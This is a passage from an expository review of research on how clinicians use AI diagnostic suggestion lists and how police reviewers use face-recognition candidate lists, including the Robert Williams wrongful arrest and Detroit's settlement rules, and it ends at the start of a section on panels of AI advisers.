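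List accuracy, like coverage, tends to rise as a list gets longer. Harada, Tomiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators*, took a diagnostic program's ten-item lists for 103 Japanese hospital patients and added ten-item lists from two other programs. The original lists included the right diagnosis for 46% of patients, and the combined lists, with up to 30 names, included it for 65%. When the researchers re-ranked the combined names and kept only the top ten, the lists included it for 52%. About two-thirds of the gain came from the extra length.

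List accuracy matters when a doctor is deciding which tests to order, because a disease that nobody has thought of is easy to miss. But no doctor can investigate 30 diseases in every patient, and each wrong diagnosis on a list may lead to an unnecessary test. First-choice accuracy matters more when treatment has to start at once.

### Ten suggestions at Dokkyo Medical University

In January 2021, 22 doctors at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan read descriptions of 16 real patients, which a program had written from the patients' answers to its questions. The doctors had two minutes per case to write up to three possible diagnoses. A randomly chosen half of them also saw the program's ten most likely diagnoses. For *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) chose eight cases in which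 the program had listed the right diagnosis and eight in which it hadn't.

| Cases | List accuracy with the AI's list | List accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 57% | 56% |
| 8 with the right diagnosis on the AI's list | 84% | 73% |
| 8 without it | 31% | 39% |

The 73% is probably 74%, because the published counts for that group add up to one answer too few.

None of the differences between the two groups is statistically reliable, but the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Its confidence interval for the overall difference runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 12. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats 16 answers from one doctor as if they came from 16 different doctors.

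If the differences are real, the list raised accuracy by about 10 points when it included the right diagnosis and lowered it by 8 when it didn't. To break even, the list would need to include the right diagnosis in about 44% of cases. The program's lists did so for 46% of the 103 patients in the later study, so the gains and losses there would have nearly cancelled out. Harada and colleagues had hoped for an improvement from 60% to 75%, which would have required lists that included the right diagnosis much more often, or much better selection.

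### How much did the doctors copy?

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), a second paper on the same trial, helps to explain this result. Among doctors who saw the AI's list, 70% of diagnoses were also on it, compared with 55% among doctors who didn't see it. Doctors often think of the same diseases as the program without seeing its list, so only the 15-point difference is evidence of copying.

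| Diagnoses that were also on the AI's list | Doctors who saw it | Doctors who didn't | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Second choices | 67% | 49% | 18 |
| Third choices | 62% | 43% | 19 |
| Interns | 79% | 53% | 27 |
| Residents | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Senior doctors | 64% | 56% | 7 |
| Doctors who trusted the AI | 78% | 55% | 23 |
| Doctors who didn't | 61% | 55% | 6 |

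The AI's list changed doctors' second and third choices more than their first choices. Doctors seem to have kept their own leading diagnosis and used the AI to fill in the lower ones. Most residents and senior doctors said they had thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns looked at it as soon as they had read the case.

Interns copied the most, as did doctors who trusted the AI, but these comparisons involve very few people. Only three interns saw the list, and the two who didn't left more of their answer spaces blank. The differences for senior doctors and for doctors who distrusted the AI were small enough to be due to chance.

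In the study by Harada and colleagues, there is no sign that doctors copied less from the AI's list when it left out the right diagnosis. Seeing the list raised the share of diagnoses that matched it from 71% to 84% when it included the right one, and from 40% to 56% when it didn't, increases of 13 and 16 points. Harada and colleagues suggest that doctors could tell to some degree when the AI was wrong, since those who saw the list matched it less often in those cases. But doctors who never saw the list also matched it less often when it was wrong, because the wrong lists had less in common with what doctors would have written anyway.

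In 15% of all cases, doctors who saw the list wrote down only wrong diagnoses that were on it. Interns did this in 25% of cases and senior doctors in 9%. It's unclear how many of these errors the list caused, because the researchers don't report how often doctors made the same mistakes without seeing it.

### One suggestion in a referral letter

Hospital doctors also get suggestions from general practitioners, who often name a suspected disease in their referral letters. This could discourage the hospital doctor from considering other diseases. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) tested this with Dutch medical interns in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*. Each intern read six fictional letters. Two gave only the main complaint (such as a painful leg), two suggested the right diagnosis, and two suggested a plausible wrong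 one.

| | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of diagnoses considered | 1.85 | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Accuracy | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Confidence out of 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Seconds per case | 120 | 134 | 140 |

Only the number of diagnoses the interns considered differed reliably. They considered fewer when the letter suggested one, whether it was right or wrong, but were no more confident in their answer. This counts against the simple idea that people become overconfident because they have too few alternatives in mind.

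The accuracy results are less informative. The main analysis included only 39 interns, so the 11-point advantage of a correct suggestion could be a real benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. The interns also named their alternatives after diagnosing all six patients, when they saw each case again, so they may have listed what they could think of then rather than what they had considered the first time.

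### Adding an AI's answer to the doctor's own list

In an experiment on skin disease, doctors listed their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's answer, whereas the interns read the suggestion before they had thought of any themselves. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) bases its main results on 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors. Each doctor looked at ten photographs and named up to three diseases for each. If the AI's answer was different, the doctor could ignore it, add it to the list or make it the first choice.

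The doctors worked with one of two AIs. The first was right 47% of the time. The second was the same program after the researchers corrected 65% of its mistakes, which raised its accuracy to 84%. These results are for the weaker AI on the eight main diseases.

| | Before the AI's answer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' first choice | 27% | 36% |
| Dermatologists' list | 37% | 60% |
| Primary-care doctors' first choice | 13% | 22% |
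| Primary-care doctors' list | 17% | 47% |

Doctors could list up to three diagnoses before seeing the AI's answer and four afterward, but the improvement in this study came from the suggestion itself and hardly depended on the extra place. When Groh and colleagues recalculated the scores with the AI's answer replacing the third diagnosis, list accuracy was still 59% for dermatologists and 46% for primary-care doctors.

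First choices improved much less, because doctors were more willing to add the AI's answer to their list than to put it first. Even with the stronger AI, primary-care doctors' first choices were right only about 31% of the time. The AI was right 84% of the time, though the comparison isn't quite fair because it chose from only nine categories, while the doctors had to name the diagnosis themselves. Still, the doctors would have done far better by always putting the AI's answer first. Groh and colleagues hadn't told them how accurate the AI was, although the doctors did see the right diagnosis after each photograph.

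The order of the buttons also affected the results. Some doctors saw the button for making the AI's answer their first choice at the top, and others saw it at the bottom. Those who saw it at the bottom used it 9 percentage points less often. Their first-choice accuracy was also lower, by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 points among primary-care doctors. For dermatologists, this difference is larger than the average benefit of the weaker AI's advice.

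When the AI was wrong, doctors replaced a correct first choice with its answer less than 2% of the time. But their lists did get slightly worse, with dermatologists naming 1.58 wrong diseases per photograph instead of 1.40.

The AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but it didn't help primary-care doctors equally with both. Without help, doctors were about 4 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The AI's suggestions widened this gap by another 5 points for primary-care doctors but didn't reliably widen it for dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care doctors may know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Cresswell and colleagues also found unequal benefits when they tested the equal-coverage lists.

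### Probabilities for several skin diseases

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared three displays. One gave a probability for every disease under consideration, another reduced the diseases to two groups, and the third showed similar images. It found that the probabilities for every disease were more useful than the similar images. This favours showing ranked diagnoses over examples, but as with the shaded grid of categories, the benefit could come from either the extra answers or the probabilities.

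They also tested a deliberately faulty AI, and it misled clinicians at every skill level, including experts. Experience therefore protects doctors less than the results for senior doctors at Dokkyo might suggest.

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a newer test of the same kind of display. The accuracy of 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80% when they saw the AI's probabilities for seven types of skin lesion, and the least skilled gained the most. The AI alone scored 81%. Because there were only seven possible answers, the AI could only help the clinicians choose among them, as in the plant and animal experiment, and couldn't suggest anything they had overlooked.

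The clinicians matched this AI but didn't beat it. The earlier result was more encouraging. The review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) reports that the clinicians studied by Tschandl and colleagues did better with AI than either they or the AI did alone.

### Lists from language models

The programs at Dokkyo and in the early skin studies are now outdated. Language models can read a full case report, give reasons for each diagnosis and answer questions about it. Several randomised experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether doctors make better lists of possible diagnoses when they use language models, although most used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

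*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of cases. Twenty American doctors worked on 302 difficult published cases, listing up to ten diagnoses for each. They worked first alone and then with either AMIE, a Google model designed for diagnosis, or internet search and other references. Doctors with AMIE could also search, but seldom did.

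In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, wrote up to three diagnoses per case, either with GPT-5's suggestions or with no help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 students were given three cases of joint and immune disease. All of them could search the internet, and half also used ChatGPT-4o, which listed five diagnoses with a likelihood for each.

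The fourth experiment, reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), used conversations instead of written cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o updated a list of possible diagnoses as they talked. One of the researchers works at the company that makes the assistant.

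| Experiment | List accuracy, without → with AI | First-choice accuracy, without → with AI | AI alone, list / first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues (compared with search) | 45% → 52% | 24% → 25% | 59% / 29% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% → 58% | 33% → 52% | 77% / – |
| Roemer and colleagues | 47% → 91% | 32% → 77% | 73% / 72% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62% → 75% | 48% → 57% | – |

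The difference between the two measures is clearest for AMIE. Doctors who used it listed the right diagnosis 7 percentage points more often than doctors who used search, but ranked it first only 1 point more often. AMIE seems to have helped them think of the right disease but not recognise it as the most likely one.

Longer lists explain little of AMIE's effect. Doctors listed 6.4 diagnoses on average when working alone, 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE. When McDuff and colleagues cut AMIE's lists to the length of the doctors' lists, their accuracy hardly changed, so the last few diagnoses added very little. Specialists who knew the full cases also rated the lists made with AMIE as more appropriate, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.8 with search. The final scores may even understate the benefit. Judging from the number of cases in which doctors added or dropped the right diagnosis, those with AMIE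 started about 5 points behind those with search but improved by 21 points, compared with 8.

In the nephrology and rheumatology experiments, doctors' first-choice diagnoses improved about as much as their full lists. Doctors in the nephrology experiment listed at most three diagnoses, so the right one could be no lower than third. They also had no search engine as an alternative to the AI. Cusacovich and colleagues found a reliable improvement in lists, but the 9-point improvement in first choices could be due to chance.

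In the rheumatology study, the students who used ChatGPT-4o first answered without it, and their published confidence figures imply that about 46% of their first answers were right. The comparison group scored 32% on the same cases. The improvement from 46% to 77% is therefore a better estimate of the chatbot's effect than the 45-point difference between the groups.

### Why doctors often do worse than the AI

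Doctors with AMIE or GPT-5 did better than doctors without them but worse than the model alone. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first list was wrong, and the doctors corrected their lists in only 85 of those cases. Bentegeac and colleagues compare this with a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a language model didn't reliably improve doctors' diagnoses even though the model alone scored 16 points higher. They also cite *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). *From Tool to Teammate* reports that doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on how they worked with it, while the AI alone scored 90%.

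One likely reason is anchoring. McDuff and colleagues found in interviews that doctors tended to hold on to the list they had written before using AMIE. The experiment may have strengthened this tendency by making them commit to a list first.

Doctors' caution protects them from some mistakes, but the nephrology figures probably understate the risk of being misled. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 1 of 69 correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. The 69 appear to be all the correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right and couldn't have misled anyone. If so, the risk when GPT-5 was wrong must have been higher than 1 in 69.

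The students are the exception, because they beat ChatGPT-4o on both measures. Most of them recognised rheumatoid arthritis in a 20-year-old woman, while the chatbot's first choice was usually juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. Its other four suggestions rarely added the right diagnosis, since its list accuracy over the three cases was only about 1 percentage point higher than its first-choice accuracy. When the students combined their own ideas with the chatbot's, their lists included the right diagnosis 91% of the time.

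In the same case, some students also abandoned the correct diagnosis, rheumatoid arthritis, after using the chatbot. Of the 34 students, 25 chose it before and 18 afterwards, while the number choosing the juvenile disease rose from one to 13. Roemer and colleagues report over-reliance in 8 of the 29 cases where the chatbot's first answer was wrong, but these 13 answers suggest a higher rate. Two students asked the chatbot about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer.

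### One diagnosis or five

Unlike these four experiments, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared a list with a single suggestion. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions, giving one diagnosis for each. Some had no help, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

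| GPT-4's output | Gain over no help | GPT-4's first answer right | Radiologists who followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 5 points | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 3 points | 65% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12 points | 80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Only the 12-point gain from step-by-step reasoning is reliable.

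Radiologists shown five diagnoses followed a wrong first answer much more often, although alternatives might be expected to make people question it. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, and in 3 of those the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five diagnoses can look like a complete list, which discourages people from thinking of others. That could explain why people miss an unlisted disease, but not why they choose a wrong first diagnosis over a correct one below it.

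The comparison puts the list at somewhat of a disadvantage, because GPT-4's answers varied with the prompt. Its first answer was right in 13 cases when it gave five diagnoses and in 16 when it reasoned step by step. It was also wrong in partly different cases, and some wrong answers may have been more tempting than others.

Spitzer and colleagues compared the formats using only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three. Judging by the published percentages, there seem to have been only eight such cases. Radiologists scored 96% with five diagnoses, 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with one diagnosis and 78% with no help. They did at least as well with the list as with the other formats, but GPT-4 was probably right in most of these cases, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people use a list whose first answer is wrong. Another analysis covered all the cases and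 adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In that analysis, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list.

### Time, difficulty and confidence

Using a language model took longer in some studies but not in others. Doctors spent about 7 minutes revising their lists with either AMIE or search, and the nephrology groups took similar times. The consultations lasted 11% longer with the assistant. Students with ChatGPT-4o took nearly 8.5 minutes per case, perhaps partly because they had to answer each case twice, while the others took just under 5.

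Cusacovich and colleagues estimate that their assistant raised list accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. Both figures are probably exaggerated. The researchers classed cases as hard or easy by how well doctors without the assistant did on them in the same experiment. Some of those doctors did badly or well by chance, which makes the assistant look better on "hard" cases and worse on "easy" ones. None of the language-model experiments reports how difficult the doctors found each diagnosis, so it is unclear whether the lists made the work feel easier.

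Doctors' confidence usually rose, and so did their accuracy. They told McDuff and colleagues that they felt more confident in their lists after using AMIE. In the nephrology experiment, median confidence was 7 out of 10 with GPT-5 and 6 without it, and lists made with GPT-5 were 20 points more accurate.

The students' confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10. Because their accuracy rose even more, they went from being overconfident by 6 points to being underconfident by 7. But while the more confident students were more often right before using ChatGPT-4o, confidence afterwards had no detectable relationship with whether a student's diagnosis was correct.

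## Lists of possible matches in face recognition

Unlike a doctor, who can write down another disease if none of an AI's suggestions are convincing, a police officer looking through a list of similar faces can't name someone who isn't on it. The person in the photograph may not be in the database, in which case the only right answer is "none of these".

### How a search works

A search starts with a photograph of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a set of numbers and compares it with every photograph in a database, which researchers call the *gallery*. The gallery might contain mugshots or photographs from driving licences or passports. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and shows the highest-scoring faces as a *candidate list*. A person then decides whether any of them is a match.

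*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Italian police use. The system searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 faces, each with a similarity percentage. If the wanted person isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong. Other systems can be set to show only faces above a chosen similarity score, so a search may return nothing.

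Coverage therefore depends on both the gallery and the software. If the wanted person is in the gallery for 60% of searches, and the software lists them in 90% of those, coverage is 54%. In the other 46% of searches, the reviewer can be right only by rejecting every face, so someone who always picks the most similar face will be wrong in all of them.

The wrong answers are also harder to reject than those in an ordinary quiz, because the software searches millions of photographs for the faces most like the one being identified. A larger gallery is more likely to contain a stranger who looks very similar.

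### Passport officers did no better than students

When someone applies for an Australian passport, the passport office searches its database in case that person already has a passport under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this check with real passport photographs. Software picked the eight faces most similar to the applicant's from a database of more than a million images. Half of the lists had an earlier photograph of the applicant in place of the least similar face. Participants saw the eight faces in random order and either picked one or said that the applicant wasn't there.

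In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists, with no time limit per list. They were right for 45% of adults, 41% of adolescents and 39% of children. The two photographs of each adult were almost ten years apart on average, which partly explains the low scores. But ageing can't explain the mistakes on lists without the applicant, where people did about as badly. White and colleagues attribute those mistakes to how well the software finds lookalikes.

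The second experiment compared students and other members of the public with two groups of passport staff. Everyone had 18 seconds per list.

| Who reviewed the lists | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |
| Someone who always answers "none" | – | 50% |

The last row is a calculation based on the fact that half the lists had no match. The average passport officer would have scored slightly higher by answering "none" every time, though participants had no reason to do this because they didn't know how many lists lacked a match. One of the researchers later wrote in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that the average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time. Most errors were therefore false identifications, not missed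 matches.

The examiners beat the untrained group by 25 percentage points when the applicant was absent and by 18 points when the applicant was present. They missed real matches about as often as everyone else, but they were much less likely to pick a wrong face. Their advantage seems to come from noticing differences between similar people.

With only seven examiners, the experiment can't show whether training made them more accurate. They had received more training than the passport officers, but they may also have been better at the task to begin with, and they worked alongside other specialists who could discuss their decisions. Experience alone didn't seem to help. Passport officers checked about 60 lists a day, yet accuracy was unrelated to length of service in either group of staff, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. White and colleagues therefore recommend testing staff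 and giving this work to those who do it well.

Matches are very rare in real passport checks, unlike in the experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent, which would be 25 out of 10,000. If the software listed the earlier photograph for 90% of those 25 and a reviewer recognised half of the listed photographs, the office would catch about 11. If the reviewer also picked someone from half of the lists for legitimate applications, there would be nearly 5,000 false alarms.

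Staff can't be working like that, or the office would be overwhelmed. They presumably learn to answer "none" nearly every time, which prevents false alarms but makes it easier to miss the rare match.

### Longer lists, rankings and scores

Each extra face on a list may be another lookalike for the reviewer to reject. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) found that both inexperienced and experienced reviewers made more false identifications and fewer correct ones with lists of 100 faces. People also took longer and were less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and people who hadn't found a match after searching seemed to start guessing.

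Face recognition software can get better at including the right person in its list while the reviewer's choice gets harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists from older and newer programs. With the newer programs, examiners were worse both at finding the right person and at rejecting lists without them, because the wrong faces were more similar.

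Ranking the candidates can anchor people on the first one. The clearest evidence comes from fingerprints, which experts also compare using computer-generated lists. In a 2012 experiment, Dror and colleagues shuffled the lists before giving them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. In the plant and animal experiment, the AI's ranking helped people, but the right name was always among the options.

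Evidence on similarity scores is less clear. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a photograph of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent. They randomly assigned the candidates similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the robber, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others, but they accused all three about equally often.

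In total, 74% of participants accused one of the three candidates, even though they could answer "none of them". In a second task, each candidate came with a randomly assigned biography instead of a score. People who accused someone chose the candidate whose biography included similar crimes 51% of the time, about twice as often as either of the others. A biography may influence people more than a score does, but the two tasks also used different faces and crimes. Most participants did badly on a test of whether they had noticed details such as the scores, so people who read those details carefully might be influenced more.

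Naser and colleagues tested a copy of the Italian system on 180 people, who each saw a face for five seconds and then looked for it in lists of 50. Half the lists didn't include it. Showing percentages had no reliable overall effect on accuracy. However, when the faces appeared one at a time and the right person was absent, people wrongly picked someone from 24% of lists without percentages, 44% with them, and 52% when told to ignore them. Each group had only 20 people, and the test for whether the effect of percentages depended on layout fell just short of significance, but it is still too early to conclude that the percentages are harmless.

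The two studies also support different layouts. Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, so that people judge each face separately instead of choosing the best match in the group. Naser and colleagues found that false identifications were least common when people saw a grid of faces, at 28%, compared with 41% for four at a time and 40% for one at a time. The difference between the grid and one at a time could be due to chance. Most of the research behind Stewart and Kukucka's recommendation involves witnesses recalling a face, whereas a police reviewer can look back at the photograph.

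### When the software calls it a match

Other systems compare just two photographs and give a verdict on whether they show the same person. In experiments reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people without a verdict correctly judged 74–88% of pairs showing the same person and 40–69% of pairs showing different people. People generally did worse when the computer gave them a wrong verdict than when it gave them none.

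*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* helps explain why. Labels such as "same person" changed how much similarity people required before calling a pair a match, but didn't affect how well they could distinguish matching pairs from non-matching ones. Reviewers know that the software selected each face on a candidate list, which may have a similar effect even without a label.

Showing people the software's score can be better than showing them only its verdict. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people were equally accurate with either, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. No participant got every answer right, even though the software did.

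People don't reliably catch face recognition software's mistakes. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), the software's advice improved people's accuracy, but they still did worse than the software alone. They overruled many of its correct answers. They also often failed to correct its errors, even when all the errors were on pairs of faces that more than 89% of people judge correctly.

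### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The police sent a blurry still from the store's security video to the Michigan State Police. The state police's software searched a database of about 49 million photographs and produced 243 candidates, according to Argueta and colleagues. An examiner chose the ninth, an expired driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams.

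The software had rated eight faces as more similar to the thief than Williams's, so the examiner relied on their own judgment of a poor image when choosing him. If the list had contained only eight faces, the examiner would not have seen Williams's photograph, though they might have picked someone else.

Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a lineup. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the civil liberties organisation ACLU, the police showed the lineup to a security contractor who had not been at the store on the day of the theft. The contractor's choice could therefore confirm little more than the resemblance that had put Williams in the lineup. The police arrested him in 2020, although he had been nowhere near the store when the watches were stolen.

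A lineup built from a search may mislead even an actual witness. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students study photographs of a "suspect" and then look for that person among six faces. In most lineups, the suspect was absent, and one of the six was instead the most similar stranger the software could find in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. The other five were less similar "fillers".

| Gallery size | Chose the lookalike | Chose each filler, on average | Correctly chose nobody |
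|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 6% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 7% | 57% |
| 24,000 | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The researchers used the largest gallery only in the second part of the study, after replacing two of the suspects, so those lineups may have been harder for other reasons. Comparing the lookalike with the fillers in the same lineup reduces this problem. People chose the lookalike about 1.3 times as often as the average filler when it came from the smaller galleries, and about 2.4 times as often when it came from the largest. The Michigan gallery was some 2,000 times larger than the largest gallery in the study, though not everyone in it would have resembled the thief in age, sex and race.

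Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make people more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence in a choice was 5.8 out of 10 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest, and the difference between the smallest and largest wasn't reliable. These averages also include people who chose a filler, so they don't measure how sure people were about the lookalike. When the suspect was in the gallery, confidence averaged 7.5.

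### What Detroit's police may no longer do

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid $300,000 and agreed to new rules, without admitting liability. The ACLU of Michigan lists the main ones:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a lineup based only on a search. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
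- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that makes a search less reliable.

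The lineup rule addresses what went wrong in Williams's case better than simply banning arrests based on a match would. Detroit's police could have said they had both a match and an identification, but both relied on the same resemblance. Evidence that Williams had been near the store would not have depended on how he looked. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 also forbids lineups without other evidence when face recognition identified the suspect.

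The software might also help by warning when the wanted person is probably not in the database. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes checking how highly the top candidate's other photographs rank. If someone has five photographs in the database and only one resembles the image from the camera, the resemblance is more likely to be a coincidence. The method can't help when the database has only one photograph of the candidate.

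Stewart and Kukucka discuss a way to check the reviewers as well. A police lineup includes fillers whom the police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks one has clearly made a mistake. But on an ordinary candidate list, anyone the reviewer picks becomes a plausible suspect. Adding a few similar-looking people who died before the crime would show how often reviewers pick someone who can't be guilty.

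### A lead, but not evidence

Police and software companies defend face recognition as a source of leads. No officer could look through millions of photographs, but the best programs in the tests cited by White and colleagues listed the right person in the top ten for up to 97% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots. Current software is much better. Leads can be useful even if they are often wrong, provided that detectives check them before anyone suffers. Quickly checking an innocent person's whereabouts to rule them out does little harm compared with leaving a serious crime unsolved.

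Human review can also help. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a study from that year in which combining the answers of one examiner and the best program gave perfect accuracy on one test. This differs from asking an examiner to approve the program's answer, because the two answers can be reached separately.

The most recent evidence shows that even untrained reviewers can catch many false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 people judged pairs of photographs. Most pairs showed different people whom commercial software had found similar. Reviewers wrongly accepted about 9% of these pairs at the software's least strict setting and 21% at the strictest. At the strictest setting, the rate was nearly twice as high for one of the four programs tested as for another, although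 all four were similarly accurate. A police force could therefore choose software whose mistakes people are better at noticing.

A stricter setting still leaves fewer errors overall, although the remaining false matches are more convincing. In a million comparisons between different people, a program that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, and these reviewers would accept about 90. A program that wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 would produce 10, and they would accept about 2.

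These figures are probably optimistic for police work. The photographs were clear, and the reviewers didn't know what the software had decided. They also recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person. Part of their success at rejecting false matches may have come from a tendency to answer "different", which was the right answer for nine of every twelve pairs.

The defence also depends on police treating a match as a lead in practice. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a Florence detective to proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio accuses the detective of arresting him for cheque fraud based solely on a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. His complaint says the department's policy already treated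 matches only as leads. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", but no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

Nobody knows how often police break such policies. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is few compared with how often police use it, but it includes only cases that came to light. Privacy SOS, a campaigning website, reports that police in Massachusetts have run at least hundreds of searches a year since 2006, yet the state's public defenders had not been told of any in their clients' cases. Defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about. In *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Nathan Rouse argues that presenting a witness's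 identification instead of the search behind it has kept courts from testing the technology's validity.

Compliance with training requirements is easier to measure, and it has been poor. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches. Detroit's audit could provide better evidence about arrests, because it covers every case since 2017 in which a warrant was based on face recognition, including those in which nobody sued.

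## Second opinions and panels of AI advisers

When several AI systems agree, their answers may be no more independent than the face search and the lineup that both identified Robert Williams.

A panel of advisers differs from a list of suggestions because its members can agree. A top-5 list from one program names five different diseases, and at most one can be right. Five advisers who each give one answer may all give the same one, and their agreement looks like evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the advisers tend to make the same mistakes.

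### What agreement is worth

Suppose the plant worker has narrowed a disease down to Septoria leaf spot or early blight and asks three programs which it is. Each program is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong about the same leaf. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of leaves, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. With five such programs, the majority is right on 83.7%.

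In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as more voters are added. But some votes are much more informative than others.

| Vote | How often it happens | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 37% | 93% |
| 2–1 | 63% | 70% |
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
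| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

A majority's reliability depends only on its margin, because each dissenter cancels out one supporter. A 3–2 majority is no more reliable than a single adviser, and a 4–1 majority is as reliable as a unanimous panel of three.

These figures assume that the advisers make their mistakes independently. Shared mistakes make agreement more common but less informative. Programs that always give the same answer are right 70% of the time, however many there are. Suppose instead that three programs copy each other on half the leaves and are independent on the rest. Their majority is then right 74% of the time. They are unanimous on 69% of leaves instead of 37%, but a unanimous answer is right only 76% of the time instead of 93%.

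A majority vote can even be less accurate than each program alone. If each of the three programs gets 30 of 100 leaves wrong, and every mistake is shared by exactly two programs, the majority is wrong on 45 leaves.

### One, three or five AIs

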